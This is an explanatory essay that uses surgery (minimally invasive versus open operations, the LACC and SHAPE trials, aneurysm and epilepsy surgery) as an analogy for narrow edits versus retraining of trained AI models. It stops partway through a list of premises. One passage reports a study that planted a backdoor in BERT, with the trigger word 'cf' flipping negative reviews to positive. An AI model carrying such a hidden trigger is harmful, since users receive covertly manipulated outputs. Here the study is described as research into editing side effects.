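# Surgery as an analogy for correcting trained AI models: narrow interventions compared with retraining

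## The surgical rule and the ways of changing a trained model

Surgeons generally prefer the least invasive procedure that will achieve the goal of the operation. AI developers face a similar choice when a trained model gives false answers, holds dangerous knowledge or behaves badly. They can make a small change aimed at that one fault, or they can retrain the model, in part or from the beginning. Several AI researchers have borrowed surgical terms for the small change, which suggests that the surgeon's preference applies to models too.

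### Open surgery, keyhole surgery and the rule

In open surgery, the surgeon makes a cut large enough to see the target and work on it directly. In minimally invasive, or keyhole, surgery, the surgeon works through a few small cuts or a natural opening, usually with long thin instruments and a camera. Surgeons can remove a gallbladder either way. In the keyhole version, according to the British National Health Service guide *How gallbladder removal is done*, the surgeon makes a small cut near the navel and a few more on the right of the abdomen, pumps in air to make room, and follows the work on a screen. The open version needs one larger cut, so the patient may have more pain and a slower recovery.

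Frampton and Kneebone (2016), in *John Wickham's New Surgery*, trace the term "minimally invasive" to 1986 and to Wickham, a British urologist frustrated with removing tiny kidney stones through large incisions in the patient's side. Wickham argued that patients feel ill after an operation because of the damage surgeons do on the way to their target. This damage comes from *access*, meaning the route to the target and the wound it makes. Some surgeons in the 1980s preferred the name "minimal access surgery", which is arguably more exact. Cuschieri (2011), who championed that name, credits the approach in *Single-incision laparoscopic surgery* with reducing "access trauma" and keeping the internal organs from drying out in the air of the operating room.

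*Extent* is how much the surgeon removes or changes once there, and it can stay the same when the access is made smaller, as in keyhole gallbladder surgery. Breast cancer surgery is the clearest example of a reduction in extent. The radical mastectomy removed the whole breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the lymph nodes of the armpit. Sharaf, Seif and colleagues (2026), in *De-escalating breast and axillary surgery in breast cancer*, report that surgeons performed it on more than 90% of patients until 1970. A lumpectomy removes the tumour and a rim of tissue around it, about one centimetre wide in one of the Milan trials. Veronesi, Stafyla and colleagues (2012), in *Breast cancer*, describe the change as a move from the "maximum tolerable" treatment to the "minimum effective" one.

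Even these two measures don't fully capture how hard an operation is on the patient. Poddi and Rungatscher (2026) point out in *Beyond Surgical Access* that a heart patient with a small chest wound may still depend on a heart-lung machine, which sets off inflammation throughout the body.

The rule appears in official advice. *Committee Opinion No 701* (2017), from the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, recommends a minimally invasive route "whenever feasible" for removing the womb in benign disease, and keeps open surgery as an option for some patients. Plastic surgeons have a more general version, the reconstructive ladder, which ranks the ways of closing a wound. The bottom rung is letting the wound heal by itself, followed by stitches, skin grafts, flaps of tissue from nearby, and flaps from further off. The top rung is a piece of tissue that the surgeon cuts free and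 reconnects to new blood vessels. The surgeon climbs only as far as necessary, which *Appendicular Soft Tissue Sarcoma Surgery in the Era of Orthoplastics* (Leitão, Soares do Brito and colleagues, 2026) describes as "choosing the least invasive solution that is sufficient to solve the defect".

The same review concerns sarcoma, a cancer of soft tissue, for which the surgeon must cut widely enough to leave no tumour at the edges, even if this causes disability. The surgeon considers economy only afterwards, when choosing how to close the wound. The rule therefore ranks only "sufficient" procedures, meaning those that would achieve the goal, and excludes a small operation that would leave disease behind.

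Not all surgeons like the ladder. Suh (2025), in *The Evolving Reconstruction Toolbox of the Plastic Surgeon*, complains that it often led colleagues to use less effective methods merely because they were on a lower rung. The alternative is an elevator, in which the surgeon goes straight to the method the patient needs. Leitão and colleagues accept the elevator but still default to the simpler method when it is sufficient.

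Surgeons sometimes have to switch from keyhole to open surgery partway through an operation. This is called *conversion*, and it is an example of what we can call *escalation*, moving to a larger intervention when a smaller one falls short. Gloucestershire Hospitals' *Laparoscopic cholecystectomy removal of the gallbladder* reports that about 1 in 100 cases are difficult, and that the surgeon may then replace four small cuts with one of 12 to 15 centimetres. Conversion is far more common in other operations. In *Ten-year outcomes of a randomised trial of laparoscopic versus open surgery*, 34 of the 125 colon cancer patients assigned to keyhole surgery had a conversion during the operation, eight of them because the surgeon could not find the tumour. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, a review of hard gallbladder cases, advises surgeons not to hesitate to convert when they need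 to, though a difficult gallbladder remains difficult through a larger cut.

### What training puts into a model

A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that turns text into a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. The *weights* are the numbers in that arithmetic that are learned during training, and they determine the model's behaviour. Llama 2 7B, a small model by present standards, has about seven billion weights.

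Training begins with *pretraining*, in which the developer starts from random weights and has the network predict each next fragment of an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm called gradient descent slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Most of what the model knows comes from this phase. Shorter phases, called *post-training*, then shape how the model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training signal comes from people's judgements about which of several answers is best.

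None of this labels any of the seven billion numbers "capital of France" or "rudeness". *Localisation*, finding the part of a network that produces the thing to be corrected, is therefore a separate research problem, much as finding the tumour was in those eight colon operations.

### The interventions, from smallest to largest

A *narrow intervention* is a change meant to alter one fact, capability or behaviour of a trained model while leaving the rest alone. Any change outside the target is a *side effect*, like collateral damage in surgery. *Retraining*, used on its own, means repeating pretraining from scratch. Several methods fall between the lightest change and full retraining, listed here in rough order of how much of the model and its training the developer redoes.

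1. An added instruction or an output filter. The developer places a standing instruction in front of every conversation, or runs a separate program that checks the model's answers and blocks some of them. The weights stay as they were, so the old behaviour is still available to anyone who can remove the instruction or the filter.

2. Steering. While the model runs, the developer adds or subtracts a direction in its internal activity, for instance a pattern of numbers that tends to accompany toxic text. This changes the computation for as long as the steering is on. It leaves the weights alone, and the developer can switch it off.

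3. A weight edit. The developer computes new values for selected weights and writes them into the model without a long training run. The selected weights change for good, unless someone restores the old values. All the others keep theirs.

4. Narrow fine-tuning. The developer trains the model a little further on a small set of examples of one behaviour. Ordinary fine-tuning can move every weight slightly. A low-rank adapter freezes the original weights and trains a small attachment to them: for a large matrix of weights *W*, the model uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are two thin matrices. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, and an adapter of rank 8 holds 65,536. The developer can detach it later.

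5. Unlearning. After training, the developer tries to remove the influence of certain data, or a certain capability. One common method is to run gradient descent backwards on the unwanted text, so that the model gets worse at predicting it, while further training on other text holds the remaining abilities in place. The target may be narrow even where the procedure touches a large share of the weights.

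6. Repeated post-training. The developer goes back to the pretrained model and repeats the later phases with better examples or better feedback. The behaviour is shaped afresh, and the knowledge from pretraining mostly stays.

7. Retraining from scratch. The developer starts again from random weights, and every one of them ends up with a new value. Only the design of the network and whatever data the developer chooses to reuse carry over. In *filtered retraining*, the developer first takes the unwanted material out of the data, so that the new model never learns from it.

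This order is rougher than a surgeon's ladder because it ranks methods by what the developer does to the model, not by how far the consequences spread. Some adjacent methods could also be swapped. The adapter in the example holds few numbers, but the product *BA* has the same dimensions as *W* and can change all of its entries at once. Whether that counts as a smaller change than an edit to a few thousand chosen weights depends on what one measures.

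### Surgery as a word in AI research

Researchers who call their methods surgery have measured different things. In *Neural Network Surgery*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021) define the term as precise tuning of a pretrained network that changes a small fraction of the weights and has minimal side effects, in contrast to an overhaul of the whole network. Their motivating example is a developer who wants a chatbot to answer "happy new year" with "happy new year". After ordinary tuning, the bot may score as well as before on the usual tests but also reply "happy new year" to a user who writes "I am happy".

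Average accuracy doesn't reveal that sort of fault, so Zhang and colleagues compared the model's scores on each individual input before and after the change. Their consistency score is the correlation between the two sets (maximum 1). In one experiment, they planted a backdoor in BERT, a language model with 110 million weights, to make it classify negative film reviews as positive whenever they contained the meaningless word "cf". Ordinary tuning achieved this and barely changed accuracy, but consistency was only 0.697. A version that changed only 1,000 weights worked equally well, with a consistency of 0.941. The choice of weights also mattered. When the researchers tuned 100,000 weights picked at random, the backdoor worked only about 56% of the time, compared with 100% under ordinary tuning, and accuracy fell from about 94% to 66%.

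That is decent evidence that a small, well-chosen change can have fewer side effects than a large one. The results are less impressive outside classification. To stop a chatbot from giving offensive replies, the same team changed 5 million of its 22 million weights, a large share for a narrow intervention, and consistency rose only to 0.390, from 0.312 under ordinary tuning.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a theorem. Take a perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, with *d* weights, and let the surgeon change *m* of them. Under some technical conditions, the set *H* of models that could result satisfies

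*m* ≤ VC(*H*) ≤ 2(*m* + 1) log₂(*ed* / (*m* + 1)),

where *e* is the base of natural logarithms and VC(*H*), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of inputs that the models in *H* can label in every possible way. Fewer changed weights therefore mean a less varied set of possible outcomes. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the risk of side effects is low, but the inference is shaky. A less varied set can still contain a terrible model. If one weight multiplies a feature that is present in every input, a large enough change to that single weight can give every input the same label.

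Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Model Surgery*, use "surgery" in a sense closer to the ordinary one. They write new values directly into selected weights, without any gradient descent on the model. They wanted an alternative to post-training, which is expensive and can erode a model's general abilities. Their method finds a direction in the model's internal activity that separates toxic from harmless text, then adjusts the weights that affect activity along that direction. In Llama 2 7B they edited 67 million weights, about 1% of the total. Toxicity on a standard set of provoking prompts fell from 51.4% to 5.17%, while the average score on four tests of general ability fell from 35.9 to 34.9.

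In one control experiment, Wang and colleagues made the same kind of adjustment to randomly chosen weights, which is roughly like operating at the wrong site. Toxicity still fell to 15.0% on the first toxicity test, though most of the benefit disappeared on a second. The edit worked best on the targeted weights, but a good part of its effect on the first test did not depend on targeting them, which complicates the comparison with surgery.

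A third usage comes from the blog track of the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. The author of ICLR Blogposts' *A Philosophy of Model Editing* applies "minimally invasive" to the aims of ROME and MEMIT, two methods for rewriting particular facts in a model. Here the thing to keep small is a region of the model's internal activity, the neighbourhood in which different wordings of the same question end up. A local edit alters that neighbourhood. A distributed one, such as a change to how the model relates countries in general to their capitals, reshapes a much larger area. The piece is a conceptual essay, and its author doubts that current methods reliably keep their effects local. (OpenAI's engineers have yet another meaning: they used "surgery" for carrying OpenAI Five, a half-trained game-playing system, over into an altered network.)

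A "small" operation on a model may be one that changes few weights, avoids a training run, or disturbs only a small region of the model's activity. A change could be small in one of these senses but not another, and, as in surgery, its size matters only as a guide to what happens afterwards. The question is whether developers who want to correct a trained AI model should prefer the smallest change that works, as surgeons do.

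## When the smaller operation wins and when it loses

To follow the surgical rule, a surgeon has to know which operations would achieve the goal. Often nobody knows until someone runs a trial that randomly assigns patients to different operations. In some of these trials, patients did at least as well after the smaller operation, but in others more patients died after it than after the larger one.

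### Colon cancer

In the 1990s, surgeons had reason to distrust keyhole surgery for colon cancer because tumours had turned up in the small wounds where the instruments went in. The Clinical Outcomes of Surgical Therapy Study Group, a network of North American surgeons, tested this concern by randomly assigning 872 patients to keyhole or open removal of the diseased bowel. The group's paper, *A Comparison of Laparoscopically Assisted and Open Colectomy for Colon Cancer* (2004), reported no visible disadvantage from the smaller operation. Within three years, the cancer had come back in 16% of the keyhole patients and 18% of the open-surgery patients, and 86% and 85% respectively were still alive. Tumours grew in the wounds of fewer than 1% of patients in either group. The keyhole patients also recovered modestly faster, typically going home after five days instead of six and needing injected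 opioids for three days instead of four.

The colon trial with the many conversions had a similar result over a longer period. After ten years, 48.4% of its keyhole patients and 46.7% of its open patients were alive. It had only 256 patients, so a true difference of ten points in either direction would not be surprising, and the American trial deserves more weight. In both trials, the researchers counted converted patients as keyhole patients, so they were comparing open surgery with a policy of starting with keyhole surgery and converting when necessary.

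In *Final survival analysis from the LACC trial defines the current standard* (2025), the Swedish cancer surgeons Salehi and Falconer list cancers besides colon cancer for which trials have established that keyhole surgery is *non-inferior*, meaning not worse than open surgery by more than a margin fixed in advance. These are cancers of the bladder, the rectum and the lining of the womb. The commentary finds no other convincing advantage for patients in those trials. Some later evidence is more favourable. According to The ASCO Post's *Postoperative Outcomes With Robot-Assisted vs Open Radical Cystectomy for Bladder Cancer*, a trial of 338 bladder cancer patients found better results over the first 90 days after robot-assisted surgery than after open surgery. The trial's main measure was the number of days a patient spent alive and out of hospital.

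### The LACC trial

Surgeons expected the same result in cervical cancer. The standard operation for the early stages was radical hysterectomy, which removes the womb, the cervix, the top of the vagina and the parametrium (the tissue on either side of the cervix). Single hospitals had published reassuring results for the keyhole version. Its share of these operations rose from 45.6% in 2012 to 75.3% in 2017, according to *Current Updates on Surgical Management of Patients with Early-Stage Cervical Cancer* (Santía, Meschini and colleagues, 2025).

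The Laparoscopic Approach to Cervical Cancer trial, or LACC, began recruiting in 2008 at centres around the world. Ramirez, Frumovitz and colleagues (2018), in *Minimally invasive versus abdominal radical hysterectomy for cervical cancer*, assigned 319 women to keyhole surgery and 312 to open surgery. The surgeons meant to remove the same tissue in both groups, so the trial varied access and held extent constant. The main outcome was disease-free survival at 4.5 years, the share of women who by then had neither had a recurrence nor died of the cancer. Let

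*d* = disease-free survival after keyhole surgery − disease-free survival after open surgery.

The researchers would have declared keyhole surgery non-inferior if the whole 95% confidence interval for *d* had been above −7.2 percentage points. Their estimate was −10.6 points, with an interval from −16.4 to −4.7. Keyhole surgery failed the test because the lower end of the interval was below the margin. A trial can fail this test merely because it is too small to rule out a difference, but here the upper end was also below zero, so the data fit poorly with keyhole surgery being even equally good.

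The trial's safety committee had stopped it in 2017, before it reached the planned 740 women, because deaths were so unevenly divided between the groups. *LACC Trial* (Ramirez, Robledo and colleagues, 2024) then reported the results with follow-up complete. The table compares the two reports, with keyhole surgery first in each pair and 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A hazard ratio of 3 means the event happened in the keyhole group at three times the other group's rate.

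| | First report, 2018 | Final analysis, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Disease-free survival at 4.5 years | 86.0% v 96.5% | 85.0% v 96% |
| Recurrences | 27 v 7 | 37 v 11 |
| Hazard ratio, disease-free survival | 3.74 (1.63 to 8.58) | 3.91 (2.02 to 7.58) |
| Overall survival | 93.8% v 99.0% at 3 years | 90.6% v 96.2% at 4.5 years |
| Deaths | 19 v 3 | 28 v 10 |
| Hazard ratio, death from any cause | 6.00 (1.77 to 20.30) | 2.71 (1.32 to 5.59) |

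The estimated effect on recurrence barely changed between the two reports, but the estimated effect on deaths shrank by more than half. The 16 deaths added between the reports were split almost evenly, with nine in the keyhole group and seven in the open group, according to counts from Salehi and Falconer. This is a common problem with stopping a trial early, because a committee tends to stop when the gap between groups looks widest, and some of that gap is luck. Even so, in the final figures there were between five and six extra deaths for every hundred women who had keyhole surgery.

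Keyhole patients got surprisingly little in return. They lost less blood and had fewer wound and heart complications, but they had more complications where the surgeon had closed the top of the vagina, and their overall complication rate was about the same as after open surgery. Santía and colleagues add that quality of life was similar at six weeks and afterwards, although most people had expected it to be much better after keyhole surgery. Keyhole surgery's share of radical hysterectomies fell from 50.4% in 2018 to 11.4% in 2020.

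### Why earlier studies had looked reassuring

Röseler, Wolff and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Controversies in the Surgical Treatment of Cervical Cancer*, examined three reviews covering 63 earlier studies in total. None of the reviews found worse disease-free survival after keyhole surgery. In one of the studies, 92.8% of keyhole patients were disease-free at up to five years, compared with 81.3% of the other patients.

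Nearly all of these studies were observational, meaning that surgeons and patients had chosen the operation. If a surgeon sends women with small tumours to keyhole surgery and women with large tumours to open surgery, the keyhole patients will do well even if the keyhole operation is the worse one. Röseler and colleagues rated both systematic reviews at high risk of bias for reasons like this. Stephen Rubin, a cancer surgeon quoted in The Cancer Letter's *Experts* (2018), complained that most of the studies were small and measured blood loss, hospital stay and complications during the operation, without following the cancer for long. They were therefore likely to miss the main disadvantage of keyhole surgery while detecting its advantages.

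Observational data could reveal the problem when researchers had enough of it and handled it carefully. Melamed, Margul and colleagues (2018) studied American cancer registry data in *Survival after Minimally Invasive Radical Hysterectomy for Early-Stage Cervical Cancer*, published alongside LACC. Among 2,461 women, 9.1% of those who had keyhole surgery died within four years, against 5.3% of those who had open surgery. Four-year survival across the whole population also began to fall by about 0.8% a year after 2006, as keyhole surgery spread. Surgeons' choice of patients can't easily explain this decline, since moving healthier women from one group to the other leaves overall survival unchanged.

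Some studies still find similar survival after keyhole and open surgery. *Long-Term Oncological Outcomes of Laparoscopic Versus Open Radical Surgery*, a matched comparison from a single hospital, reported five-year survival of 95.8% after keyhole surgery and 95.5% after open surgery. Surgeons at that hospital may be unusually good at the keyhole operation, or the matching may have missed whatever led them to choose it for some women and not others. These explanations are hard to distinguish with a study of this design.

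### Why the smaller wound might have done harm

Nobody has established the cause, but most proposed explanations involve tumour cells spreading during the operation. In keyhole surgery, the surgeon often moves the womb with a uterine manipulator, a rod inserted through the vagina and cervix, which can press on the tumour or break it. Röseler and colleagues describe a large European study in which women who had keyhole surgery with a manipulator had 2.76 times the recurrence risk of women who had open surgery. Without the manipulator, the risk was similar to that of open surgery.

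Cancer cells can also escape when the surgeon cuts the vagina to free the cervix. *A Minimally Invasive Treatment Approach for Early-Stage Uterine Cervical Cancer* raises the possibility that loose cells spread in the abdomen if the surgeon makes this cut inside the gas-filled abdomen. Pedro Ramirez, who led LACC, also suspects the gas itself. In a release carried by Medical Xpress (2024), he spoke of the "innate risks of expanding the abdomen with gas".

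The escape of tumour cells during surgery would explain why other cancers behave differently. Salehi and Falconer point out that a tumour of the bladder, rectum or womb lining is enclosed in its organ, whereas the surgeon may expose a cervical tumour when separating the cervix from the vagina. Escape also fits some findings about cone biopsy, in which a doctor cuts a cone of tissue out of the cervix before the main operation and may remove the visible tumour with it, leaving less to spill. Mulugeta-Gordon, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in the Surgical Management of Cervical Cancer*, report that women who had keyhole surgery without an earlier cone biopsy had 5.64 times the recurrence risk of women who had a cone biopsy followed by open surgery. A separate registry study found no worse outcomes after keyhole surgery among women who had the biopsy first. But doctors are more likely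 to do cone biopsies on small, slow tumours, so the comparison has the same weakness as the earlier studies.

Rubin offers a different explanation. Some surgeons prefer the open operation because they can feel the tissue with their fingers, which he thinks may help them cut a wider margin around the tumour. On his account, a surgeon working through a small wound has less information and so can leave some of the tumour behind.

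Surgeons' skill may also have affected the LACC results. To join the trial, a surgeon had to submit two videos and the results of ten keyhole operations. *The role of minimally invasive radical hysterectomy for cervical cancer*, by European specialists in keyhole and robotic gynaecology, objects that nobody knows how the organisers judged the videos or how many surgeons they turned away. It also notes that all the recurrences in the first report came from 14 of the 33 centres, which might mean that a few centres operated badly.

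The clustering is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose 34 recurrences fell at random on 33 centres of equal size. The expected number of centres with at least one would be

33 × (1 − (32/33)³⁴) ≈ 21,

so a dozen centres would have none even if every surgeon were equally good. The real centres enrolled different numbers of women, which lowers the expected figure further. Fourteen may still be low, but it doesn't show much by itself.

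### The case against LACC, and the trials that will test it

Brian Slomovitz, another of the surgeons in The Cancer Letter, observed that the keyhole patients did about as well as patients in older records, while the open patients did better than expected. The trial's designers had assumed 90% disease-free survival after open surgery, but the actual figure was 96.5%. This is a reason to be cautious about the size of the effect, but only a weak reason to doubt its direction. The open group had the same kinds of tumour as the keyhole group and was treated in the same years, while women in older records may have differed in either respect.

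Salehi and Falconer accept that LACC defines the present standard of care, but they think 48 recurrences are too few to justify permanently discarding an established technique. They note that the organisers checked surgeons' skill only for the keyhole arm, and that 84% of keyhole patients had conventional keyhole surgery, which robot-assisted surgery had largely displaced by the time the trial ended. Both critics work on a rival trial, and Falconer is a board member of Surgical Science, a company that makes surgical simulators. Their objection to the small number of events is still reasonable. The three trials that followed LACC should together add 552 events if they run as planned.

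Two of these trials restrict the operation in ways that relate to the suspected causes. RACC, which Falconer leads in Europe, and ROCC, in North America, both compare robot-assisted with open surgery and ban manipulators that pass through the cervix. *ROCC/GOG-3043* (Leitao, Bixel and colleagues) also requires surgeons to contain the tumour in both arms. Its investigators plan to enrol 840 women, with safety checks after 370 and 640, and expect results in 2030.

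The RACC trial has finished recruiting, with 900 women. Its first results, published in October 2026, cover only recovery. According to Karolinska Institutet's *Similar recovery after robot-assisted and open surgery for cervical cancer* (2026), complications occurred during 5.7% of robot-assisted operations and 10.0% of open ones, mainly because of a difference in less serious events. Within 30 days, the complication rates were 33.4% and 34.8%. The trial's main results, on recurrence, are still to come.

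If women in these trials do equally well after either operation, surgeons will have good reason to blame LACC's result on technique. They still won't know which part of the technique was responsible, because the new trials change the equipment, the handling of the tumour and the selection of surgeons together. If patients do worse again after robot-assisted surgery, the harm probably comes from something harder to remove, such as the gas used to inflate the abdomen. So far, there is one large randomised result on survival, and it favours open surgery.

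### SHAPE: a smaller extent

LACC does not show that women with early cervical cancer need a larger operation in every sense. In the SHAPE trial, which varied how much tissue the surgeon removed, researchers assigned 700 women with low-risk tumours, no more than two centimetres across and not deeply invasive, to radical hysterectomy or to simple hysterectomy, which leaves the parametrium in place. They tested the smaller operation because earlier studies had found that the cancer had reached the parametrium in fewer than 1% of such patients. Removing this tissue does damage because nerves to the bladder, bowel and sexual organs run through it.

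After three years, the cancer had returned in the pelvis in 2.17% of women after the radical operation and 2.52% after the simple one. The difference of 0.35 percentage points (90% confidence interval −1.62 to 2.32) met the test for non-inferiority. The simple operation also had larger benefits than LACC's patients gained from a smaller wound. *Novel Treatment Concepts for Cervical Cancer* (Danisch, Postl and colleagues, 2025) reports rates of urinary retention of 0.6% after the simple operation and 11.0% after the radical one, and rates of incontinence of 2.4% and 5.5%. Women who had the simple operation also reported better sexual health.

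SHAPE has its own weaknesses. The cancer can also return outside the pelvis, and Mulugeta-Gordon and colleagues note that distant recurrences occurred in 2% of the simple hysterectomy group and 0.6% of the radical group. Tarney and Darcy (2025) point out in *Long-Term Survival in Patients With Low-Risk Cervical Cancer* that the trial was also too small to settle whether survival differs. In their registry study, seven-year survival was 93.9% after simple hysterectomy and 95.4% after radical hysterectomy, according to CancerNetwork's *Simple vs Radical Hysterectomy Shows Comparable Survival in Cervical Cancer* (2025). This offers some reassurance, since the gap is small enough to be chance.

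Most women in SHAPE had keyhole surgery, which had worse results than open surgery in LACC. Among those who had the simple operation, the cancer returned within 4.5 years in 12 of the 281 keyhole patients (4.3%) and in three of the open patients (5.3%). The trial did not randomly assign women to keyhole or open surgery, and three recurrences are too few for a reliable comparison. Still, keyhole surgery may have little cancer to spread when the tumour is small and a biopsy has already removed part of it. Smaller incisions could be safe for these women but dangerous for women with larger tumours.

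The smaller operation also depends on knowing beforehand that the tumour is small. ConCerv, an earlier study of conservative surgery without a comparison group, included 16 women who had a simple hysterectomy before anyone recognised that they needed cancer surgery. Santía and colleagues report that the cancer came back in two of them, and in none of the 36 women who had a cone biopsy first and then a planned simple hysterectomy. These numbers are tiny, but both groups had the same basic operation, and the main difference was what the surgeons knew about the cancer when they chose it.

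### Aneurysm repair: an early benefit that fades

In the LACC trial, the disadvantage of keyhole surgery appeared within a few years. The disadvantage of a smaller operation can take much longer to appear, as it can in the repair of an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery that may burst and kill. In open repair, the surgeon cuts into the abdomen and sews a fabric tube into the artery. In endovascular repair, the surgeon passes a folded tube up from the groin and opens it inside the bulge, so that blood flows through the tube. The weak wall stays in place, and if blood leaks around the tube, the bulge can start growing again.

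In the EVAR 1 trial, British researchers assigned 1,252 patients to either endovascular or open repair. Endovascular repair was safer at first, with 1.8% of patients dying within 30 days of the operation, compared with 4.3% after open repair. By four years, however, 41% of the endovascular patients had had a complication after surgery, compared with 9% of the open repair patients, and they needed more repeat procedures.

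Patel, Sweeting and colleagues (2016) followed the patients for up to 15 years in *Endovascular versus open repair of abdominal aortic aneurysm in 15-years' follow-up*. During the first six months, the death rate in the endovascular group was 0.61 times that in the open group. After eight years it was 1.25 times as high, and the rate of death from the aneurysm was 5.82 times as high. The last ratio has a wide confidence interval (1.64 to 20.65) because few patients were left. Aneurysms that burst after the repair caused most of the excess, killing 13 endovascular patients and two open patients in that period.

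The smaller operation looked better at six months, but over the whole follow-up neither operation had a clear advantage in total deaths. The better choice therefore depends partly on how long the patient is likely to live. The early benefit may be all that matters for a frail man of 82, while a healthy 62-year-old has more reason to worry about what happens ten years later. These patients had their operations between 1999 and 2004. Newer devices may last longer, but finding out whether they last a decade requires following patients for that long.

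### The brain

The brain is the organ most like an artificial neural network, and operating on it risks kinds of side effects that matter less elsewhere in the body. In temporal lobe epilepsy, seizures often begin in the hippocampus and amygdala, two structures deep in the side of the brain. In the standard open operation, the surgeon removes part of the skull, then the front of the temporal lobe, then the deep structures behind it. Wiebe and colleagues (2001), in *A Randomized, Controlled Trial of Surgery for Temporal-Lobe Epilepsy*, found that after a year, 58% of the patients assigned to surgery were free of seizures that impair awareness, against 8% of those assigned to drugs alone.

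Laser ablation is the smaller alternative to open surgery. The surgeon drills a hole a few millimetres wide, slides an optical fibre into the hippocampus and heats the tissue until it dies, watching the temperature on a scanner. This needs a smaller opening than open surgery and destroys less tissue. It also spares the outer part of the temporal lobe, some of which open surgery removes.

That outer part helps people retrieve the names of things, particularly on the left side, where most people's language is. After left-sided surgery, naming declined in 43% of patients who had the open operation and 9% of those who had the laser. The size of the gap depends on the test. *Better object recognition and naming outcome with MRI-guided stereotactic laser amygdalohippocampotomy* (Drane and colleagues, 2015) reports a decline on at least one naming task in 21 of 22 patients after open left-sided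 surgery and in none of the laser patients. The patients in that comparison were not randomised, but selection alone is unlikely to explain such a large effect.

Verbal memory, however, declines at similar rates after the two operations. This makes sense because both destroy much of the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories, so reaching it by a more delicate route can't spare verbal memory.

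The laser is also somewhat less likely to stop the seizures. Wu and colleagues (2019) followed 234 laser patients in *Effects of surgical targeting in laser interstitial thermal therapy for mesial temporal lobe epilepsy*, and 58% were free of disabling seizures at one and two years. In Wiebe's trial, 64% of the patients who actually had the open operation were free of them after one year, and many hospitals report about two-thirds. The position of the laser burn mattered as well as its size, with patients doing better when it reached further forward and included more of the amygdala.

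The rule of choosing the least invasive sufficient operation doesn't settle this case, because neither operation is certain to be sufficient. A teacher who depends on finding words quickly might reasonably accept a risk of continued seizures that is a few percentage points higher, while a lorry driver who needs to be seizure-free to work might not.

#### Functional mapping

A surgeon can't tell which areas of the brain handle language by looking, and their position varies from person to person. Surgeons usually find them by *functional mapping*. The surgeon wakes the patient during the operation and applies a weak electric current to one spot on the brain's surface at a time, while the patient counts or names pictures. The current briefly disrupts the tissue beneath it, reversibly mimicking the damage that cutting there would do. If the patient stops speaking or can't find a word, the surgeon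 marks the spot and leaves it alone.

*Functional outcome after language mapping for glioma resection* (Sanai, Mirzadeh and Berger, 2008) describes 250 patients who had language mapping during removal of a brain tumour. The surgeons stimulated 3,281 spots, and about 94% produced no language problem. A week after surgery, 56 patients had new or worse difficulties with language. Six months later, 52 of them had returned to their earlier level or improved on it.

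Mapping also weakens the link between removing less tissue and doing less harm. De Witt Hamer and colleagues (2012) pooled studies covering 8,091 patients in *Impact of intraoperative stimulation brain mapping on glioma surgery outcome*. Severe lasting deficits occurred in 3.4% of patients whose surgeons used mapping and 8.2% of those whose surgeons did not. Surgeons who used mapping also removed the whole visible tumour in 75% of cases, compared with 58% without it. Mapping lets surgeons remove more with less harm by showing them where to stop. However, the studies were observational, and some of the difference may exist because hospitals that use mapping have better surgeons.

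The method protects only the functions that the surgeon tests. A patient who names pictures perfectly throughout the operation may still be worse afterward at planning a week or reading facial expressions.

#### Diaschisis

Even a perfect map of what each part of the brain does would not show how damage to one part affects others. In 1914, the neurologist Constantin von Monakow introduced the term *diaschisis* for a loss of function in an undamaged part of the brain that has lost its input from a damaged part. The clearest example involves the cerebellum, at the back of the head, where each half receives signals from the opposite side of the upper brain. After a stroke on the left side of the upper brain, scans often show reduced blood flow and energy use in the right half of the cerebellum, although the stroke did not damage it. The distant region sometimes recovers as the brain adjusts.

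How far the effect spreads depends heavily on which connections the damage breaks. In *Focal brain lesions to critical locations cause widespread disruption of the modular organization of the brain*, Gratton and colleagues (2012) scanned people with localised brain injuries. A healthy brain divides into networks of regions that are active together. Some regions are hubs with many links inside one network, and others are connectors that join several networks. Damage to connectors blurred the division between networks across the whole brain, including the uninjured half, while damage to hubs had no noticeable effect on it.

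## The argument from surgery to AI models, and what makes a change small

Evidence from surgery applies to AI models only by analogy, so its weight depends on whether operating on a patient and editing a neural network are alike in the relevant ways.

### How to judge the analogy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the usual form of such an argument. A source (here, surgery) resembles a target (here, the correction of AI models) in some known respects and has a further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too. The philosopher Mary Hesse divided the comparison into three parts, using terms from John Maynard Keynes. The *positive analogy* consists of the known similarities, and the *negative analogy* of the known differences. The *neutral analogy* consists of features of the source that may or may not hold in the target,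 and the argument's conclusion always comes from this group.

A long list of similarities doesn't make an argument strong. In 1785, Thomas Reid suggested that other planets might support life because they orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and several of them have moons. Having moons has no obvious bearing on life. Hesse therefore required a causal link, in the source, between the similarities and the feature at issue. She also rejected any analogy in which an essential part of that causal link fails in the target. By her standard, physicists' old analogy between heat and a flowing fluid became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that Hesse's rule is too strict as it stands, because what counts as essential depends on what the analogy is for.

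Even a good analogy may only show that an idea is worth testing. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, guessed that metal points would attract lightning as they did the fluid, and then called for an experiment to check.

The positive analogy between surgery and model correction is fairly extensive. A surgeon and a developer both try to correct one fault in a working system that nobody assembled part by part. In both, a single part can serve several functions, and damage to one part can upset others, as in diaschisis. One difference, which belongs to the negative analogy, is that a patient remains the same patient after even the largest operation, whereas retraining from scratch produces a different model. Whether smaller changes to a model cause fewer side effects belongs to the neutral analogy, and only experiments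 on models can settle it.

### The premises

The surgeon's preference carries over to a particular fault in a particular model if five premises hold.

1. The narrow intervention achieves the goal as well as retraining would. A developer should reject this premise if the fault comes back when users rephrase their questions, or after a little further training, while a retrained model stays free of it. In surgery, this is the premise that failed in the LACC trial.

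2. The narrow intervention does less harm elsewhere. The evidence against this would be a comparison in which the narrowly corrected model lost more of its other abilities, or acquired more new faults, than the retrained one. The two models must be equally successful on the target, because an edit that barely works will often have few side effects as well.

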